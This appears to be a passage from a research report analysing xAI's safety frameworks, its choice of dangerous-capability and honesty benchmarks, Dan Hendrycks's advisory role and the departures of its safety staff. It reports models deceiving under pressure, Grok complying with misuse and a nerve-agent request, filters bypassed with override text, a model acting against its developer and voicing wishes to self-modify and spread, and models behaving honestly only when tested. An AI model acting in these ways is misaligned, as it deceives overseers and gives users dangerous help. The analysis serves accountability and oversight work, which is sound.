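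xAI promised an update within three months but took six. The August 2025 framework drops the placeholders, sets two firm thresholds and names outside partners for the first time. xAI wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and kept the same tests, thresholds and partners. The December description of BioLP-bench, a biology test, has a stray footnote and page number in the middle of a sentence. Someone apparently pasted the text from a PDF of the August framework, so xAI probably did not reconsider its choice of tests that winter.

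| Test | Hendrycks's part | February drafts: example threshold (reference score) | August and December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCT, virology | Co-author | 15% (experts 22.1%, best model 35.4%) | Named, no threshold |
| WMDP, biology questions | Co-author | 65% (GPT-4 82.2%) | Named, no threshold |
| WMDP, cyber questions | Co-author | 50% (GPT-4 55.3%) | Named, no threshold |
| LAB-Bench, ProtocolQA questions | None known | 50% (experts 79%) | Absent |
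| BioLP-bench, laboratory protocols | Adviser | 20% (experts 38.4%) | Named, no threshold |
| Cybench, hacking | None known | 30% (best model 35%) | Named, no threshold |
| MASK, honesty | Co-author | Lies in under 50% of cases | Lies in under 1 in 2 cases |
| Utility tests, a model's values | Co-author | Four limits, such as a corrigibility score above 0.2 | Absent |
| Sycophancy test | None known | Absent | Named, no threshold |
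| Internal biology and chemistry queries | Unknown | Absent | Answers under 1 in 20 restricted queries |
| Outside partners | | None named | SecureBio, NIST, RAND, EBRC |

xAI credited four organisations with helping to identify the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon at which its filters should refuse help: SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics; NIST, the American standards agency; RAND, a policy research organisation; and EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists. It credited only SecureBio with helping to build the internal set of queries. In December xAI added general references to NIST's risk management framework for AI, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the practices of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

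According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, the first version of the Grok 4 system card attributed some cyber testing to a fifth partner, the UK AI Security Institute. A day or two later, xAI removed the institute's name without announcing the change, but kept the claim that third-party testing had found Grok 4 less able than a professional hacker.

### WMDP

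*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. Questions about actual weapons would have helped attackers, so the team asked about knowledge close to it, such as the separate components of a cyberweapon. For instance, a question may test whether the model understands a common hacking tool.

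Software scores a model by taking whichever letter from A to D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, then calculating the share of correct answers. Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott report scores of 60% for human experts and about 87% for OpenAI's o1 model in *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

The team also tested whether the proxy works. Reviewers had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the team gave these to two openly available models. Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after the team trained them to lose hazardous knowledge. This is decent evidence that the proxy works, though it comes from only two models.

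The test is much less useful for models that score high. Li, Pan and colleagues warn that while a low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge an attacker needs, a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) compare many of the questions to a science quiz and note that leading models were near the test's ceiling by June 2025.

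### The Virology Capabilities Test

VCT covers practical laboratory work. A typical question describes a virus, the cells it is growing in, the conditions, the time elapsed and what has gone wrong, and asks for the most likely cause. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and the team discarded any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

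In the format that xAI cited in February, a question can have several correct answers, and a candidate must select all of them to get the point. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio had matched to their specialities. Their scores were low partly because of this strict format and partly because the answer key was based on what a few virologists agreed on, which individual experts missed more often than SecureBio had expected. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on matched questions.

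Changing a test's format can change the score a great deal. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that o1 scored 59% on 350 virology questions from SecureBio when it had to pick a single answer. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores on VCT, lists the same model at 35%. The two question sets may differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI reports that Grok 4 scored 60% on VCT through the programming interface and 71% on the website, compared with 22.1% for the experts, and calls this performance superhuman. xAI used only the questions without images and did not specify the answer format. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only about 54% on VCT, which suggests that xAI tested Grok 4 under easier conditions. The margin in xAI's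 card is therefore probably too large. Grok 4 probably did outperform the experts, though, since Justen (2025) found in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* that even the older o3 did about twice as well as the experts on the text-only questions.

### MASK

MASK tests whether a model will say something it otherwise treats as false. It measures a tendency rather than an ability, so it is not a dangerous capability evaluation. xAI includes it because a model that deceives people may be harder to control.

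Each item has a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to lie, and a neutral version of the same question. In one pressure prompt, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo whose job is to attract visitors, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. To check that the model's belief is stable, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, ask the neutral question three times and add two indirect yes-or-no questions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of item, including ones that press the model to invent statistics, stand by an earlier falsehood or continue a draft that already contains one.

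A second AI model reads the answers and turns each into a definite claim. With S as the claim under pressure and B as the stable belief, an item counts as a lie when S ≠ B, and the score is

P(Lie) = (items where S ≠ B) / (all items)

Evasive answers and items where the model has no stable belief stay in the denominator but do not count as lies. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time.

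"The MASK Benchmark" compares models with one another and gives no human baseline. Of the ten models in its main table, xAI's Grok 2 lied most often, at 63.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, at 26.6%. In a different set of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate on facts but tended to lie more.

### BioLP-bench and Cybench

BioLP-bench consists of laboratory protocols, each altered to include one mistake that would ruin the experiment and some harmless changes. The model has to find the mistake and explain it in its own words. Experts average 38.4%, and Grok 4 scored 47% through the API. In its February drafts, xAI correctly described the answers as open-ended but labeled the test multiple-choice in a table a page later. Someone familiar with BioLP-bench might be expected to notice the error, so it is a small hint that Hendrycks did not check the whole draft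 closely.

Cybench has 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions. The model can use tools, for example to run code, and must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Grok 4 completed 43% of the tasks.

### How many of the tests Hendrycks co-wrote

Hendrycks co-wrote WMDP, VCT and MASK, three of the six public tests that xAI named in August 2025. He is the last-named author of the WMDP paper, and the references in the Grok 4 card list him for VCT and MASK. They list other people for Cybench and for Anthropic's sycophancy test, and only Igor Ivanov for BioLP-bench. But Hendrycks disclosed in his article with Hiscott that he had advised on BioLP-bench, so he had some part in four of the six.

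Hendrycks had co-written four of the seven tests in the February drafts. The fourth was the set of utility tests, which use a model's choices between outcomes to infer whether it values things like power or its own spread. These tests come from *Utility Engineering*, a paper by Mantas Mazeika, Hendrycks and others. The Grok 4 card has results from nine public tests, four of which Hendrycks also co-wrote. The fourth there is AgentHarm, which measures whether a model will carry out harmful tasks that take several steps.

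The count is weak evidence about how the tests reached xAI, even though half is a large share for one researcher. Ho and Berg found that the three public biology tests most common in AI companies' system cards were VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP. Hendrycks co-wrote two of them, so a company that simply picked the most popular tests would have used some of his work.

WMDP also lists Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, among its more than fifty authors, with xAI as his affiliation. The paper came out in March 2024, almost a year before the first draft of the framework, so xAI did not need an adviser to tell it that WMDP existed. Hendrycks had been advising the company for eight months by then and may have been the reason Ba took part, but no public source shows whether he was.

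### The tests that xAI named early

xAI's first draft included VCT scores more than two months before Hendrycks and Hiscott announced the VCT paper in the week of 22 April 2025. The draft gives the paper's exact average for experts, 22.1%, and a top score of 35.4% for AI models as of January 2025. The top score is probably that of o1, which TakeOverBench lists at 35%.

These results do not seem to have been published earlier. OpenAI had mentioned SecureBio's virology questions in December 2024, so outsiders could have known the test existed, but OpenAI's card does not call it VCT or give the experts' score. Whoever wrote this part of xAI's draft had seen unpublished results.

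Hendrycks had the paper's results as a co-author, but other companies had them too. Chow reported in Time, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, that the researchers had sent the results to the major AI companies months before publication. He describes xAI's framework as a response to those results. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* goes further, saying that xAI added new safeguards because of the paper.

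Both accounts seem too generous. xAI had promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025 regardless of the virology results, and its draft listed safeguards that it might "potentially utilize". The results may well have influenced the draft. But if the researchers sent them to every large company, xAI could have received them without Hendrycks as an adviser.

MASK is harder to explain that way. Ren and colleagues published it in March 2025, about a month after xAI's first draft. xAI had cited the paper in February under an earlier title, "Beyond Truthfulness: Evaluating Honesty in Large Language Models". The utility tests are similar. *Utility Engineering* came out in the same month as the drafts, and xAI had already set example thresholds for four of the paper's measures, including separate ones for coercive and non-coercive power.

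The footnotes fit this account. In both drafts, xAI linked to a published paper for WMDP, LAB-Bench, BioLP-bench and Cybench but gave no link for VCT, MASK or *Utility Engineering*. By August it had added links for MASK and *Utility Engineering* and replaced MASK's old title with the final one.

The Center for AI Safety worked on VCT with SecureBio, on MASK with Scale AI, and also on *Utility Engineering*. Neither SecureBio nor Scale AI worked on both VCT and MASK. The simplest explanation is that one person with access to the Center's unfinished work contributed to xAI's draft, and the obvious candidate is Hendrycks, the Center's director, who was also xAI's adviser. Still, researchers often show drafts to friends at other organisations, so an xAI employee who knew people at the Center could have got the same papers. The evidence for a personal connection between the Center and xAI is good,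 but the evidence that Hendrycks was that connection is only moderate.

Two other passages resemble the work of Hendrycks and his co-authors. The safeguards in the February drafts include circuit breakers, a method that interrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce something hazardous. xAI described the method as a use of representation engineering, a technique from a 2023 paper that Hendrycks co-wrote. By August, the framework no longer included circuit breakers.

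The August text, however, adds an account of the stages of developing a biological weapon, from "ideation" to "test", that matches a passage in the WMDP paper almost word for word. xAI cited a different work for it, by Nelson and Rose, and both texts may have drawn on that work. The WMDP paper was public, so even if xAI copied the passage from it, that would show only that the drafter had read the paper.

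### Other ways to arrive at the same list

xAI's biology tests are easy to explain without any adviser. The February drafts name four: VCT, WMDP, BioLP-bench and the ProtocolQA part of LAB-Bench. All four, or close versions of them, are in the o1 card that OpenAI had published two months earlier. OpenAI had rewritten 108 ProtocolQA questions so that the model had to answer in its own words, and had used WMDP as a supplementary test without publishing the scores. An xAI employee told to write a framework before the Paris summit could have started from that card and then looked up the papers.

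xAI certainly borrowed from competitors elsewhere. The Grok 4 card includes MakeMeSay, an OpenAI game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword, as well as Anthropic's sycophancy test. The o1 card does not account for MASK, the utility tests or the experts' score on VCT, though, and OpenAI used its own collection of hacking tasks where xAI chose Cybench.

Other developers' later use of the tests shows how ordinary most of the choices became:

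- OpenAI continued to use VCT. SecureBio ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol before that model's release in 2026.
- Anthropic had included VCT results in its system cards by April 2025, according to Chow. The card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, has results for several parts of LAB-Bench. Anthropic also used Cybench on its 2025 models.
- Google DeepMind reported WMDP scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, name it among the companies that have cited SecureBio's tests in their system cards or frameworks.

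Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which TakeOverBench quotes, describes VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". xAI did not belong to the Forum in early 2025, so it would have needed another source, such as its own adviser or the VCT researchers, who mailed out their results. By February 2026, SecureBio was licensing tests to several companies, so a developer could get them through an ordinary contract.

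Apart from Hendrycks, SecureBio is the most likely to have brought VCT to xAI. It led the work on the test, and by August it was working with xAI closely enough to build a private set of queries for the company. But xAI did not mention any collaboration in February, and it thanked its four partners for work on filters, without suggesting that they had helped choose the tests. The collaboration may also have begun through Hendrycks, whose Center had worked with SecureBio on both WMDP and VCT. If so, crediting SecureBio would not reduce his role.

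### What became of the thresholds

xAI's example thresholds for VCT, ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench in February were all well below the scores of human experts. This fits Hendrycks's published views. In April he and Hiscott complained that companies were setting thresholds so high that a real virologist, who could do serious harm, might count as no cause for concern.

None of the thresholds for dangerous capabilities survived until August. Grok 4 would have exceeded every one that xAI could have applied to it:

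| Test | Example threshold, February | Grok 4, August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VCT | 15% | 60% |
| WMDP, biology | 65% | 87% |
| WMDP, cyber | 50% | 79% |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 47% |
| Cybench | 30% | 43% |

The comparison is a little unfair, because xAI switched off Grok 4's safeguards for these tests and the drafts don't specify whether the thresholds applied with safeguards on. But xAI could have clarified this and kept the thresholds. If Hendrycks suggested them, the company took his tests and dropped nearly all of the rules for acting on the results.

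The two thresholds xAI adopted in August concern how a model behaves. Neither could have delayed Grok 4, which Nolan reported had been on sale since July.

Under the first, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in the set that xAI built with SecureBio. xAI did not specify whether this includes questions from people trying to get around the safeguards. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025), the filter on users' questions missed 3% of restricted biology queries, which is within the threshold, but 20% when the tester added text meant to override the safeguards. The model may have refused some of the queries that the filter missed, so the share it answered could be lower.

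This kind of average is also a poor guide to what a determined person can get. If each rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 versions would have about a 64% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). In practice the attempts are not independent, and AI Lab Watch's critic points out that someone who finds a working method can use it every time. He also reports that about a week after xAI published the framework, Grok 4 still complied with a direct request for instructions to make a nerve agent. It stopped soon afterwards.

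A model meets the second threshold if it lies on fewer than half of the MASK items. Grok 4 lied on 43%, apparently after being instructed to be honest. Eight of the ten models in Ren and colleagues' table would have passed. Because evasion does not count as lying, a model could pass without giving any honest answers.

The critic's deeper objection is to using MASK for this purpose at all. The test measures whether a model will promote a false conclusion when instructed to, and he argues that this has almost nothing to do with whether it would secretly pursue its own goals. A model with such goals would have good reason to behave honestly in a test, especially one as easy to recognise as a question about woolly mammoths. He is right that a good score would be weak evidence of safety, but a bad score is more informative than he allows, because people who supervise a model have to rely partly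 on what it tells them. For the same reason, a tolerance of one lie in two is very hard to defend.

xAI soon released a model that exceeded the threshold. Its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, six days after the framework, reports that the model, which writes software, lied on 71.9% of the MASK items. xAI released it anyway, reasoning that it had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The critic calls this a breach of the framework, though the framework did allow that the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh a bad result on one test. In December, xAI retained the threshold and repeated its promise to add thresholds for other tests, but did not add any.

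## How much could xAI's own safety staff do?

By 2025 xAI employed a few safety specialists, so it did not rely only on Hendrycks for advice about severe risks. These specialists apparently ran tests and changed how the company trained its models, but no public account describes them delaying a release. Most of the evidence comes from former employees, through a team leader's farewell message, a lawsuit by an engineer whom xAI dismissed, and anonymous interviews.

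### Norman Mu's team

Norman Mu led xAI's work on safety in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. When he announced on X that he was leaving, he wrote that he had led the safety team through "our first official Risk Management Framework, our first model cards" and the first rounds of safety training. Moth quotes the announcement in *Half of xAI's Co-Founders Are Gone. The Safety Team Went With Them*, a post on the programmers' site DEV.

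He probably used "official" to mean the August 2025 framework, because the two February versions were drafts. His message doesn't show who chose the tests in the drafts, but it makes Mu a candidate. Mu and Hendrycks had written papers together, including *AugMix* (2019), on making image classifiers more robust, and *HarmBench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. If Mu had joined xAI by February 2025, he could have got the Center's unfinished papers from people he already knew there.

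Moth dates the message to February 2026, but December 2025 is more likely. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in The Washington Post (*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*) that three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* names Mu, Vincent Stark and Alex Chen as the three, and adds that none of them gave a reason. They left a few weeks before users began using Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people, some of them apparently children.

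Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues at the Post that xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other competitors had dozens of people on similar teams. Devin Kim, the engineer who is suing xAI, later testified that three of its 200 technical employees worked on safety training. The two figures agree, but they may not be independent, because Kim had left xAI by the time the article appeared and could have been one of the Post's anonymous sources.

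Two or three people can run many ready-made tests, such as the public question sets behind most of the results that xAI published in August 2025. They would have struggled to run an uplift trial, even if they knew how, because it takes much more staff time.

One former employee told The Verge that "Safety is a dead org at xAI", according to TechCrunch's *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* in February 2026. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", The Verge reported in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* xAI had published test results for several models, so the second claim is literally false, but it is more believable as a description of the company's priorities. Safety staff at X, the social network that had merged with xAI, told the Post that they struggled to work out which xAI team to contact with their concerns.

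Musk and xAI did not answer the Post's questions. When reports said the safety team had gone, Musk replied, as quoted by Moth, that safety was everyone's job and not "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams and made the safest cars and rockets. He is right that a department without power can earn a company more trust than it deserves, which is also the main objection to outside advisers, but he could have given the department power. His comparison with SpaceX also omits that the Federal Aviation Administration licenses rocket launches, while no American agency has to approve a new version of Grok. And if testing is everyone's job, someone still has to know whether a low score means that the model lacks an ability or that the tester wrote a clumsy prompt.

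xAI did not follow Musk's remark very strictly. It advertised for more safety staff after the image scandal, and in October 2026 a company witness still spoke of a safety team that could look into a problem, as The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026) reports.

### Devin Kim's case

Kim's account is much more detailed than Mu's, but he is suing xAI and SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed *Complaint, Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026. The allegations had not been tested in court when eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) covered them. Everything below about Kim's time at xAI is his version unless another source is cited.

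Kim joined from Scale AI in April 2024, when xAI had about thirty employees. At Scale he had led a project that produced training data for OpenAI, to help its models detect violent or pornographic material. This was content moderation, not dangerous capability evaluation, so he had only a loose connection to the safety community. Before accepting the job he asked to speak to Hendrycks and to Guodong Zhang, an xAI co-founder, about the company's approach to safety, and those conversations helped persuade him. Advisers can evidently help with recruiting, as Im-Sung Lee did at Samsung.

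At xAI, Kim built a platform called Starfleet Academy, where thousands of workers produced training data and evaluated models. He then led the creation of Nebula, a tool that let researchers inspect a model's behaviour and follow its scores across evaluations. He knew the practical side of testing well, though mostly as a builder of tools. xAI promoted him in December 2024, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, another co-founder. He started raising concerns the same month.

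| When | What Kim raised | With whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | Too few resources and too little support for safety, after the release of Grok's image generator | Hendrycks, Ba |
| January 2025 | The risk that Grok would give usable help with bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks, Ba |
| July 2025 | The need for stronger tests of biological risk and for training Grok to refuse dangerous questions | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
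| August and September 2025 | Racial and political bias in Grok | Ba, Zhang, Hendrycks, the safety team, the legal department, Musk |

In June 2025 Kim and Hendrycks began a joint study of Grok's political bias and its treatment of different racial groups. Kim moved to the safety team full time in July, after the "MechaHitler" episode, and also helped collect data on catastrophic risks such as bioweapons. He updated Musk on the bias study on Friday 12 September and planned to present it to the company's leaders the following week. On Monday evening Ba told him the safety project was "not working out". Kim called Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for firing him. Ba had Kim end the call and fired him. Hendrycks argued with Ba again that night and later told Kim that Ba kept changing his reason.

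By Kim's own account, the project that Ba ended and the talk he was about to give concerned bias, so a verdict in his favor may show little about how xAI treated dangerous capability evaluations. He also warned that people could misuse Grok to develop explosives and biological weapons, and some press coverage gives the impression that xAI dismissed him for this. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, for example, describes him as claiming that he lost his job after giving these warnings. Kim argues that he had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting violations of the law, and he could succeed on that point without proving that Grok was dangerous or that its tests were poor. His lawyers also allege that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting, a motive unrelated to safety.

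xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment on the suit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. TechCrunch also asked Ba for a response, as Samaa TV notes, and he does not seem to have given one publicly. It is quite possible that Ba had complaints about Kim's work that a court will hear and the public has not.

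Kim repeated his allegations before the New York City Council on 16 October 2026. xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, had missed an earlier hearing and sent a witness only after a subpoena. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that the witness, government affairs manager Gabriela Castillo Madrid, testified under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations. The Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying. A government affairs manager might not know why an engineer left, though the lawsuit had been in the news for four months. Her testimony neither confirmed nor denied Kim's allegations. Kang adds that Kim claimed the company had pressured him to bypass safety features. The complaint doesn't describe any such pressure, so this claim needs more support than the rest.

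Kim has obvious interests in the case. He is asking for damages, and since June 2026 he has been president of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the risks he says xAI ignored. The Center announced his appointment a week before he sued, and he sued three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity would hurt SpaceX most. The Center is run by Hendrycks, who could confirm more of the story than almost anyone else. But Kim gives dates, names the people he spoke to and describes a written report that xAI's lawyers received. If he invented these, xAI should be able to show it from its own records.

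### Musk, Ba and the tests for a coding model

Ba, a co-founder of xAI, led "research and safety efforts" at the company, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). Kim alleges that in autumn 2024 Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and said his only aim was to reach superintelligence quickly. When Kim, Hendrycks and others later asked for stronger safety measures, Ba allegedly answered that "AI safety is useless". He also allegedly resisted adding safeguards to Grok 4 before its release in July 2025.

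The complaint is fairly favorable to Musk. Kim's lawyers write that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba disregarded his instructions. Their most specific example concerns Grok Code 1, apparently the model that xAI released as Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025. They allege that Ba misdescribed parts of the model to avoid tests that European law required, that he indicated he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly, and that Musk eventually had to intervene.

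The timing makes sense because, since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. But Kim's lawyers do not say which test was at issue, what Ba misdescribed or what Musk ordered. xAI published a card with test results for the model that month, which is consistent with Musk having insisted on testing, though xAI may have planned those tests anyway.

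Kim also says Musk told him on 12 September that Ba, when asked, could not name a single rubric, or scoring guide, that xAI used to evaluate its models. This allegation is harder to interpret, because Ba co-wrote the paper on WMDP, a test that xAI used. Both could be true, since some of the paper's many co-authors may have contributed very little. The allegation is also second-hand, as it relies on Kim's memory of what Musk said about a conversation with Ba.

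Other former employees blamed Musk. One of The Verge's sources said Musk was deliberately making the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. Siddiqui and colleagues found Musk had pressed staff to increase the time people spent talking to Grok, while xAI loosened its limits on sexual material and ignored internal warnings. The complaint also contains some evidence against Musk. Kim's lawyers blame the "MechaHitler" episode on clumsy instructions that xAI gave Grok because Musk wanted a model that rejected anything he considered "woke". Kim also wrote to Musk on the night he was dismissed to ask for his job back, and Musk did not reply.

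Musk may have wanted safety tests related to weapons and compliance with European law while regarding limits on offensive or sexual content as censorship. That would explain why Kim, who worried about both kinds of safety, saw him as an ally and others saw him as the problem. It would also fit xAI's published August framework, which has a threshold for weapons-related questions. But Kim's lawyers had a reason to emphasise the split, because an employee who was carrying out the owner's instructions is a more sympathetic plaintiff than one who opposed the whole company.

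### The departures of early 2026

On 10 February 2026 Ba announced that he was leaving, shortly after another co-founder, Tony Wu. By Nolan's count at least six other researchers had left within a few weeks, and half of the twelve founders had now left. A few days later TechCrunch counted at least 11 engineers leaving in addition to Ba and Wu. Babuschkin, whose emails with Hendrycks had led to the advisory post, had left in August 2025.

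Former employees told The Verge that people had become disillusioned with xAI's neglect of safety and its failure to catch up with OpenAI. Musk said the company had reorganised to "improve speed of execution" and had to part with some people, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, which also reports that several of those who left were using money from the SpaceX deal to start companies. The Information linked Wu's and Ba's exits to Musk's dissatisfaction with Grok's progress. Ba gave no grievance in his farewell post (The Decoder, 2026). He predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves would probably be running within a year, and said he wanted to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture".

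Safety probably played only a small part in most of these exits. The departures that mattered most for testing were earlier ones, Kim's in September and Mu's in December. Kim's lawyers write that most of the safety team left after his dismissal, though in a team of three that could mean two people. Within about five months, xAI had lost its safety lead, its most outspoken internal critic and the executive who had allegedly obstructed them both. If Ba was the main obstacle, testing should have become easier after he left.

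### Knowing how to test and having the power to delay

xAI did not lack people who understood testing. It had Mu, who had worked on HarmBench, and Kim, whose tools its researchers used to follow evaluations. Kim's complaint also names an Alex Pan on the safety team, who is apparently the Alexander Pan listed second among the authors of WMDP. With Hendrycks as well, xAI had unusually good connections for a company with so few safety staff.

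These people seem to have succeeded when granting their requests required little of the company. In July 2025 Kim asked for stronger biological tests and for training that would make Grok refuse dangerous questions. In August xAI published its biological test results and a limit on how many restricted questions a model could answer. The work may have been under way before he asked, but either way the company was doing some of what its safety staff wanted, although the complaint tends to suggest it refused everything. Mu's team also got several rounds of safety training into the models. Unlike a document or an adviser's recommendation, this training changes what the public can obtain from Grok.

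They had much less success with anything that might have delayed a product. Ba allegedly rejected safeguards for Grok 4 shortly before its release. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 although it lied far more often in tests than the company's new framework allowed. One of The Verge's sources said that many decisions about what to release were made in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. Even with sound test results, a safety specialist who has no right to stop a release depends on someone in that chat reading them. Another source said, according to AIChief's retelling of the interviews, that engineers put changes straight into the live product, for a long time without any human review.

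By these accounts, only Musk could reliably overrule Ba. This helped with the coding model, but it made the safety staff dependent on Musk, who divided his attention among several companies. Kim got a meeting with him on a Friday and lost his job the following Monday. Hendrycks, who had influence with Musk when he first became an adviser, argued with Ba twice that night but could not save the job of the colleague he had been running a study with.

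These accounts all come from people who lost arguments inside xAI, and managers sometimes have good reasons to overrule specialists. A safety team can ask for tests that would delay a product by months and reveal very little. But xAI could have given its staff's judgement more weight by requiring a safety lead's approval before each release, or by promising to hold back any model that failed a test. In 2025 it did neither in any form that delayed a model.

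Authority and know-how are also hard to separate. Someone at xAI decided that two or three people were enough for safety, which limited both the tests the team could run and what it could do with the results. A specialist who never gets the staff to run an uplift trial cannot teach anyone else how to run one, and takes most of what he knows with him when he leaves.

### From xAI into the safety community

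Kim then moved in the opposite direction, from an AI company to a safety organization. In Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), Hendrycks praised his knowledge of the research infrastructure that safety work depends on. The Center introduced Kim as joining "from xAI" and did not mention that xAI had fired him almost nine months earlier. He was to lead its research, which by then included AI political manipulation, a subject close to the study that Ba had ended. The Center thus gained someone who had worked at a large developer and seen how it collects data and evaluates models. The semiconductor firms in Corredoira and Rosenkopf's study gained knowledge in a similar way, by learning from the companies their former engineers had joined.

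The appointment also put Hendrycks in a strange position. If he kept advising xAI until November 2026, he spent five months advising a company that his own organisation's president was suing over a dismissal Hendrycks had witnessed by telephone. This makes it slightly less certain that he was still advising xAI when he gave up his advisory posts.

Kim joined xAI as an engineer with experience in content moderation and a strong interest in safety. He met Hendrycks through the company, worked with him there, and joined the Center only after xAI dismissed him. So despite his present job, he is not an example of someone from the safety community bringing its methods into xAI.

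## Did xAI's testing last after those people left?

xAI went on testing its models for dangerous capabilities after Kim, Mu and Ba had gone. Its cards of April, July and August 2026 all give scores on VCT, WMDP and some version of MASK, the three tests in its 2025 frameworks that Hendrycks co-wrote. But the safety framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 doesn't name a single test. Hendrycks was probably still advising xAI when it published all of these documents. A comparison of the company before and after the departures can therefore show how far the testing depended on its staff, but very little about how far it depended on him.

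### The routine before the departures

xAI already had a routine when Mu announced in December 2025 that he was leaving. It had published cards for Grok 4 and Grok Code Fast 1 within a week of each other in August. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed on 19 September, four days after Ba dismissed Kim. In November xAI described its tests of Grok 4.1 as "largely similar" to those of Grok 4. A ready-made exam is easy to repeat once someone has written the code to run it, so a few more cards with the same exams would show only that nobody had deleted the code.

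### The Grok 4.20 card

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has the date 7 April, when the model was already available to the public. Grok 4.20 scored 91% on WMDP's biology questions, against a human baseline of 61%, and 54% on VCT, against 22%. It lied on 27% of the items in a modified version of MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4.

xAI suggests that the model lied less because it had become better at following instructions. If so, the improvement may not be worth much, since a more obedient model will also obey bad instructions. Another result in the card supports this worry. When the operator's instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along with it in 32% of the test scenarios, twice the rate for Grok 4, and xAI gives the same explanation.

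That second result comes from an automated audit, the most ambitious part of the card, which xAI based on Anthropic's Petri 2.0 tool. The software expands short handwritten scenarios into detailed situations and pressures Grok to misbehave. Grok 4.20 acted against xAI's interests in 4% of the relevant scenarios, down from 12% for Grok 4. When asked what it would do without any duties or constraints, it gave answers about wanting to modify itself, become more intelligent and spread. xAI published these answers, which a company that only wanted to look safe would probably have left out.

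Outside testers also examined an early version of the model. Some tested which requests it would refuse, mostly in areas of catastrophic risk, and others looked for deception and scheming. xAI didn't name the testers or publish their findings.

Eleven of the tests and tools that xAI named came from outside the company, if the three parts of LAB-Bench count as one:

| Origin | Tests and tools |
| --- | --- |
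| Hendrycks among the authors | WMDP, VCT, MASK, AgentHarm, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy test, Petri 2.0 |
| Universities | AgentDojo (ETH Zurich), Cybench (Stanford) |
| OpenAI | MakeMeSay |
| FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory | LAB-Bench |

Hendrycks co-wrote five of the eleven, compared with four of nine in the Grok 4 card, so his share hardly changed. The new one was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that xAI used to check whether Grok was overconfident. BioLP-bench, on which he had advised, was no longer included.

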